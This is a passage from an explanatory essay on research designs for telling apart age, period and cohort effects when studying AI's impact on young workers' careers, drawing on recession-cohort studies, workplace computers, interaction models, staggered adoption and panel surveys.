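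Using parental leave to separate experience from age has a serious problem, because AI may affect how much leave people take. A junior accountant who is losing work to AI may take a longer leave, and her missing experience would then result from her weak position rather than cause it. Parents may also return to shorter hours or different duties. To limit the first problem, a study could use only leave that ended before November 2022, when nobody could have chosen its length in response to ChatGPT. It could also compare parents of children born just before and just after the cutoff date for a reform that lengthened paid leave.

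## Following entry classes and birth cohorts over time

Comparing early and late beginners relies on differences between people in the same year. Researchers can also look at the same birth cohort or entry class again a few years later, which is the only way to see whether the effects of a bad start fade.

### What a follow-up in 2030 could settle

Suppose a survey measures the share of people who work in the field they trained for. The exposure gap in this share was 0 at ages 22, 26 and 30 in both 2018 and 2022. In 2026 it is −10 percentage points at age 22 and still 0 at 26 and 30. A 2030 survey covers a new group of 22-year-olds, born in 2008, and the people born in 2004, who are now 26.

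| Gap at 22 in 2030 | Gap at 26 in 2030 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | The barrier is at entry, and people get past it |
| 0 | −10 | The barrier has gone, but the harm has travelled with the people who met it |
| −10 | −10 | The barrier remains, and the people who met it in 2026 have not recovered |
| 0 | 0 | The trouble was temporary |

If the harm has persisted as the group aged, researchers would still need to follow people who started work later than usual to learn whether it affects people born around 2004 or everyone who started work around 2026.

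The test works because the gap broke away from a flat trend. If the gap had widened steadily at every age since 2010, there would be no break to follow, and researchers could not use the 2030 survey to separate the causes. When there is a trend as well as a break, they have to follow the departure from the trend, so they need enough years of data from before 2022 to estimate that trend.

A new shock in 2030 that affected only 26-year-olds would make the test unreliable. For example, if AI became able to do the work of people with four years of experience, the gap at 26 could be −10 even if people born in 2004 had recovered from their bad start. Yearly surveys would help to detect this. A gap that shrinks from −10 at age 22 to −7, −4 and −1 over the next three years, then returns to −10 in 2030, points to a new shock. A gap that stays at −10 throughout looks more like lasting harm.

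But AI might improve gradually, so that each year it can do the work of people with one more year of experience. People born in 2004 would then keep the gap as they got older, and everyone younger would have it too. The 2030 survey would show −10 at both 22 and 26, exactly as if the barrier at entry had remained and nobody had recovered from it. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers need some variation in how much AI affected different people when they started work.

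### Which entrants researchers can follow now

The university class of 2023 was the first to graduate after ChatGPT came out, and by summer 2026 its members had worked for up to three years. People who turned 22 in 2023 will leave the 22–25 age band in the American payroll data during 2027, as they turn 26. Those who were already 22–25 in November 2022 are less useful to follow because many had found jobs before ChatGPT existed.

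Norway's registers are well suited to the task. As Hernæs and Kostøl describe, every employer reports its jobs each month, including occupation, start date and pay, and researchers can calculate each worker's age to the month from the registers. Hernæs and Kostøl's data start in January 2021, so a study could compare the 2023 and 2024 entry classes with people who started in 2021 and 2022. The comparison would need care because employers hired unusually many people in some months of 2021 and 2022.

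Hernæs and Kostøl also warn that, as occupations evolve, employers may change how they classify ambiguous job titles. A worker could then appear to leave an exposed occupation without changing jobs. Following people's pay as well as their occupation codes would reduce this problem.

Public American data are less suitable. Meng and Chen note that theirs lack information on first jobs, training and later careers. Researchers can still follow a birth cohort through surveys that interview different people each time, since a random sample of people born in 2001 should represent that cohort in any year.

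### Graduating in a recession

Economists have used such surveys to study people who started work in a recession, over far longer periods than are yet possible for the entrants of 2023. In *Unlucky Cohorts*, Schwandt and von Wachter (2018) studied Americans who entered work between 1976 and 2015. Their main surveys did not ask when people had started work, so they estimated the year as birth year plus years of schooling plus six. For each year of experience up to fifteen, they then related workers' earnings to the unemployment rate in the worker's state in the year the worker started.

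This design avoids the APC identity because it doesn't require dividing the general rise in earnings into age, period and cohort effects. For example, two groups might start work in 2009 in different states, one with unemployment 3 percentage points higher than the other. If their pay is compared in 2014, both groups have the same entry year and five years of experience, so entry class, experience and calendar year can't explain a difference between them. The method also accounts for lasting differences between the states.

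Schwandt and von Wachter found that a 3-percentage-point rise in unemployment cut earnings at entry by about 11%. The loss shrank to 2.6% after ten years and then faded to zero. The total loss was about 60% of one year's average earnings. Early losses came from both working less and earning less per hour, while later losses came mainly from lower hourly pay. The losses were largest for nonwhite workers and people who had not finished high school.

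Other studies also find losses, but of different sizes. Schwandt and von Wachter cite work by Philip Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Andrew Heisz, who found that a 3-point rise in unemployment cut the initial earnings of Canadian college graduates by about 6%. Lisa Kahn studied Americans who left college around the deep recession of the early 1980s. The New Republic's *What's the Cost of Graduating in 2009?* quotes a summary of her results by Peter Orszag, then the White House budget director. Equitable Growth's *Are the advantages of a college degree declining?* reports a later study by Joseph Altonji, Kahn and Jamin Speer. The table converts all four results to the loss per point of unemployment.

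| People | Loss at entry | Later loss |
|---|---|---|
| All US entrants, 1976–2015 (Schwandt and von Wachter) | 3.7% | 0.9% after ten years, then none |
| Canadian college graduates (Oreopoulos and colleagues) | 2% | Fades over time |
| US college graduates, early 1980s (Kahn) | 6–7% | Still detectable after 15 years |
| US college graduates, 1974–2011 (Altonji and colleagues) | 2.5% | 0.45% a year on average over ten years |

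The figures are not strictly comparable. For example, Kahn's are for wages and use the national unemployment rate, while Schwandt and von Wachter include less educated workers, who tend to lose more. A single fixed effect for each entry class would also mislead, because losses change with time since entry. Altonji and colleagues found that graduates who started in a large recession lost 10% in the first year but an average of 1.8% a year over ten years.

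*Did Timing Matter* (Rinz, 2019) followed birth cohorts for ten years after the start of the Great Recession. Younger workers lost the largest share of their earnings, up to 13%. Their employment recovered faster than that of older workers, but they remained less likely to work for high-paying employers. A study of young people in the AI era that tracked only employment could therefore find a recovery while their pay was still behind. Rothstein (2025) published a ten-page corrigendum to *The Lost Generation?*, his study of people who entered work after the Great Recession, so readers should check figures quoted from the original against it.

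People can also respond to a recession by staying in education or moving to another state, which would distort the comparison. Schwandt and von Wachter therefore calculated the unemployment rate that people born in a given state and year would normally have faced when they finished their education. Leaving migration aside, if 60% of people born in a state in 1980 would normally finish at 18 and 40% at 22, the figure is 0.6 times the state's 1998 rate plus 0.4 times its 2002 rate. This figure depends on place and year of birth, which people cannot change to avoid a recession. Using it gave results very similar to the main ones, which suggests that delays and moves had little effect.

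### Applying the recession design to AI

Unemployment rose at different times and by different amounts across states, but ChatGPT reached every state in the same month. An AI study would need another source of variation, such as regional differences in the jobs that beginners usually took before 2022. Suppose that 40% of those beginners in one region and 20% in another went into exposed occupations. If AI harms beginners, the 2023–2026 entry classes should have fallen further behind earlier ones in the first region than in the second. Researchers could follow these classes in both regions for ten years to see whether the difference fades.

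The regions would also have to be alike in everything else that changed after 2022. A region with many exposed jobs probably also has many jobs that people can do from home, so remote work remains a rival explanation. Interest rates are another if the region's employers depend more on borrowing.

Studies of AI also have fewer entry classes to learn from than studies of recessions, because there is one release date and only a few classes have entered work since then. In a later paper, Schwandt and von Wachter use evidence from several recessions and count 46 million Americans, over 30% of prime-age workers in the 2019 labor force, who first entered work in a year with a recession.

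Losses from AI may not fade the way recession losses do. After a recession, employers start hiring again, and people who had a bad start can still find the junior work they missed. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model an economy in which young workers choose between earning more now and gaining experience that raises their pay later. Junior tasks teach people how to do more demanding ones, so automating them can disrupt learning as well as reduce pay. If this happens on a large scale, entrants could stay behind even after hiring recovers. The model gives a reason to expect lasting harm, but it is theoretical and is not evidence that such harm has happened.

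### Workplace computers

Computers offer a longer record of a new technology at work than AI does. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, used US census data on men aged 16–64 to compare the spread of information technology after 1980 with that of new manufacturing methods, such as electricity and assembly lines, after 1900. For the later period, they scored occupations by how much the industries employing them spent on information technology. Instructors, scientists and managers were among the highest-scoring occupations.

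After 1980 the relative pay of these occupations rose quickly, but their share of employment grew only after 2000. All of the growth came from younger workers, because older workers did not move into these occupations. After 1900, by contrast, younger and older workers contributed about equally to the growth of manufacturing jobs.

Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the new work was to existing work. In 1900, older workers in other occupations did tasks that resembled factory work more than their counterparts' tasks in 1980 resembled computer-intensive work. When the new work is very different, few experienced workers can switch to it, so pay in the growing jobs rises and encourages people who are still choosing their skills to prepare for them. The change then takes decades, as younger cohorts replace older ones.

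This gives some support to the idea that a generation can adapt better to a technology, although the advantage need not come from growing up with it. In the model of Adão and colleagues, new generations have an advantage because they choose their skills after the technology arrives, so a person who was 12 when computers spread and one who was 18 might both have had time to prepare. The finding is also about moving into growing occupations, not about using the technology, and in 1984 the youngest workers did not lead in computer use.

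For AI, the prediction depends on which jobs grow. If AI creates work similar to what experienced people already do, older workers should be able to move into it. If the new work needs quite different skills, growth in those jobs may come mainly from people who start their careers in the 2030s. Exposed occupations may also shrink, and the evidence from computers is little help in predicting who would lose in that case.

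### Testing whether a cohort departs from the pattern

Once a researcher has several years of data, the simplest next step is to plot a line for each birth cohort against age. Fosse and Winship did this for the strength of Americans' loyalty to their political party. The lines were hard to read, so they split them into an overall trend within cohorts, an overall trend between cohorts, ups and downs shared by all cohorts in particular years, and a remainder. Loyalty grew stronger as people got older, but each cohort started out less loyal than the one before it. The trend within cohorts still combines the effects of ageing with those of the passing years.

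Luo and Hodges go further and test whether a particular cohort is unusual. Their age-period-cohort-interaction model follows from their objection to treating a cohort effect as a fixed addition to age and period effects:

outcome = average + age effect + period effect + departure for that age and year

The departures along one diagonal of the table belong to one cohort. The analysis then has three steps:

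1. Test whether the departures as a whole explain more of the outcome than age and period effects alone. If they do not, there is no evidence that cohorts matter.
2. Test the departures for each cohort separately.
3. For each unusual cohort, calculate the average departure and whether the departures rise or fall as its members get older.

When the average is below zero, a falling trend means the disadvantage is growing, a rising trend means it is fading, and no clear trend means it is roughly constant.

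Luo and Hodges used the model to study American women's labor force participation between 1990 and 2017, with about 1.2 million survey records for white women and 181,000 for black women. White women born around 1950 to 1960 participated more than their age and the year would predict, and their lead grew as they got older. Those born around 1965 to 1980 participated less than predicted and fell further behind with age. Far fewer cohorts of black women differed from what age and year predicted. Black women born around 1950 participated more than predicted, but their lead didn't clearly grow or shrink with age. Adjusting for education or number of children changed these patterns little.

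The table below uses the three ages in 2022, 2026 and 2030 to show what the model would estimate about AI under two possible results for people born in 2004. In both, their gap is −10 at age 22 in 2026. In the first, the gap stays with them, so in 2030 they are at −10 at age 26 and the new 22-year-olds are at 0. In the second, they have recovered by 2030 and the new 22-year-olds are at −10.

| Result | Departure at 22 | Departure at 26 | Average | Reading |
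|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm travels | −5.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | Constant disadvantage |
| Barrier at entry | −2.2 | +1.1 | −0.6 | Fading disadvantage |

The model separates the two cases, but it understates the harm. When the harm stays with a cohort as it ages, the average gap is −3.3 at age 22 and −3.3 in 2026, and the average of the whole table is −2.2. The expected gap for 22-year-olds in 2026 is −3.3 − 3.3 + 2.2 = −4.4. The actual gap is −10, but the departure is only −5.6 because the harmed cohort lowers the averages used to calculate the expected gap. For the same reason, people born in 2008, who suffered no harm, appear to be 4.4 points ahead.

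The model also cannot detect a straight-line difference between cohorts, so it cannot show whether each generation is doing steadily worse. In the invented table that three explanations fit equally well, every departure is zero. Luo and Hodges accept this limitation because they aim to measure a different kind of cohort effect, not to solve the identification problem.

The recent cohorts of most interest in studies of AI are also the hardest to test, because they have been observed so few times. Luo and Hodges advise caution about a cohort with only one or two observations, and in a table with four-year steps, people born in 2004 will not have a third until 2034. If each cell holds a single figure for a continuous outcome, such as average pay, the model cannot be used to tell whether a departure from the age and period effects is real or random, although there are partial remedies. An average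 age effect is also a poor description when outcomes rise with age in some years and fall with age in others.

Wide age and period bands also cause problems. In the study of women's work, five-year age groups and five-year periods produced cohorts that each spanned nine birth years. In a study of AI, cohorts that wide would mix people who started work before and after ChatGPT. Luo and Hodges suggest using finer data and setting cohort boundaries by what people experienced. For AI, one cohort might be everyone who was 18 to 21 in November 2022.

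### Places that adopt AI at different dates

If countries or employers adopt AI at different times, researchers can compare people of the same age and birth year who first encountered it at different career stages, which a single worldwide release date would not allow. Suppose that employers in country A adopt AI in 2024 and those in country B in 2028. People born in 2004 who start work at 22 do so in 2026, after AI has arrived in A but two years before it arrives in B. Comparing the two groups in 2034, when both are 30, would hold age, birth year and calendar year constant and show whether encountering AI at the start of a career matters.

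The countries would have to be similar in other ways, or at least likely to have followed the same path without AI. They may not be, because employers usually adopt AI for reasons related to their prospects. AI might also affect country B before 2028 if employers there hired less in anticipation, or if companies in country A took over some of its work.

Using earlier adopters as the comparison can also mislead when effects grow over time. Suppose the exposure gap at age 22 is −10 in A and 0 in B in 2028, just before B adopts AI. Two years later it is −16 in A and −6 in B. Both gaps have widened by 6 points, so a researcher who compares B with A would conclude that AI had no effect in B. Researchers should instead compare B with places that have not yet adopted AI, but these will become scarce.

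Even the date of adoption is hard to establish. Hernæs and Kostøl cite two Norwegian estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2025, one of 30% and the other of 55%. They also cite a study of 39 countries in which AI exposure reduced job advertisements more where employment protection was stricter, so two countries with the same adoption date may still respond differently. Meng and Chen recommend linking records of recruitment, replacement and departures to AI use measured before the employer made those decisions.

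### Repeating the same trial

The company in the invented trial of an AI assistant could repeat the trial in 2036 with new staff of the same ages to learn whether younger people gain more because of their age or their birth year.

In the 2026 trial, 24-year-olds gained 3 problems a day and 54-year-olds gained 1. If gains fall steadily with age, 34-year-olds gained about 2.3. If the pattern comes from age, 34-year-olds in 2036 should also gain about 2.3. If it comes from birth year, they should gain 3, because they were born in 2002, like the 24-year-olds in the trial.

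The prediction holds only if nothing else changes the gains between the two trials. A better assistant could raise the gain for everyone, and the company could not separate this from a difference between birth cohorts. It could avoid part of the problem by keeping a copy of the 2026 assistant and testing it on the same kinds of problems in 2036. This would make it more reasonable to assume no calendar trend in the gains, which most studies have to assume without evidence. Staff in 2036 will still have used much better AI elsewhere, however, and may find the old assistant frustrating.

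The trials would also have to be large. If agents' daily output has a standard deviation of 4 problems, detecting a difference between 2.3 and 3 would take about 1,100 people aged 34 in each half of each trial, or 4,400 in all. Most companies do not have that many support agents of one age.

### Overlapping panels

A panel study interviews the same people repeatedly. In an overlapping design, researchers start a new panel every few years and follow each one long enough that the panels cover some of the same ages. The psychologist K. Warner Schaie set out a general scheme for such studies in 1965. An AI study might recruit 22-year-olds in 2026, 2028 and 2030 and interview each group every year for six years. It would then observe 26-year-olds from three birth cohorts, in 2030, 2032 and 2034.

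Panels let researchers see how each person changes, unlike repeated surveys of different people. If the share of a cohort in exposed jobs stays the same, a panel can show whether the same people kept their jobs or whether some lost them while others got in. It can also record when people first applied for work, including those whom employers never hired. Panels still cannot separate the linear effects of age, period and cohort.

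A recovery can look stronger than it is if people without exposed jobs are more likely to drop out of the panel. Suppose a panel follows 100 people who trained for exposed work, and 50 of them have such jobs at 26. If 20 of the people without such jobs and 5 of the people with them have dropped out, researchers will find 45 of the remaining 75, or 60%, in exposed jobs. The estimated gap between exposed fields and other fields is less biased if people in other fields drop out in the same way. Researchers can check for this bias by interviewing a fresh sample of people of the same age, who have not had the chance to drop out and whose answers are not affected by earlier interviews.

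### Comparing the designs

The designs suit different questions and take different amounts of time. The years in the table are those that a study of people entering work in 2026 would need.

| Design | What it separates | Main assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One follow-up after a break | A barrier at entry from harm that lasts | Earlier trends would have continued, and no new shock hits one age group | Several years before 2022, and until 2030 |
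| Entry conditions that vary by place, as in recession studies | A lasting effect of a bad start from age, year and entry class | Places with more exposed jobs would otherwise have changed like the rest | Entry classes from before 2022, and until about 2036 |
| Interaction model | An unusual cohort from the average age and year patterns | Straight-line differences between cohorts do not count | At least three observations of each cohort, so until 2034 with four-year steps |
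| Different adoption dates | AI's arrival from other events in the same year | Adoption dates are unrelated to prospects, and AI in one place does not affect another | Years before the earliest adoption, and several years after it while some places have not adopted |
| Repeated randomised trial | Age from birth year in the gains from AI | Gains from the same assistant do not change with the calendar year | Two trials about ten years apart, so until 2036 |
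| Overlapping panels | Changes in individuals from changes in who is in the group | People who drop out resemble those who stay | Three panels of six years each, so until 2036 |
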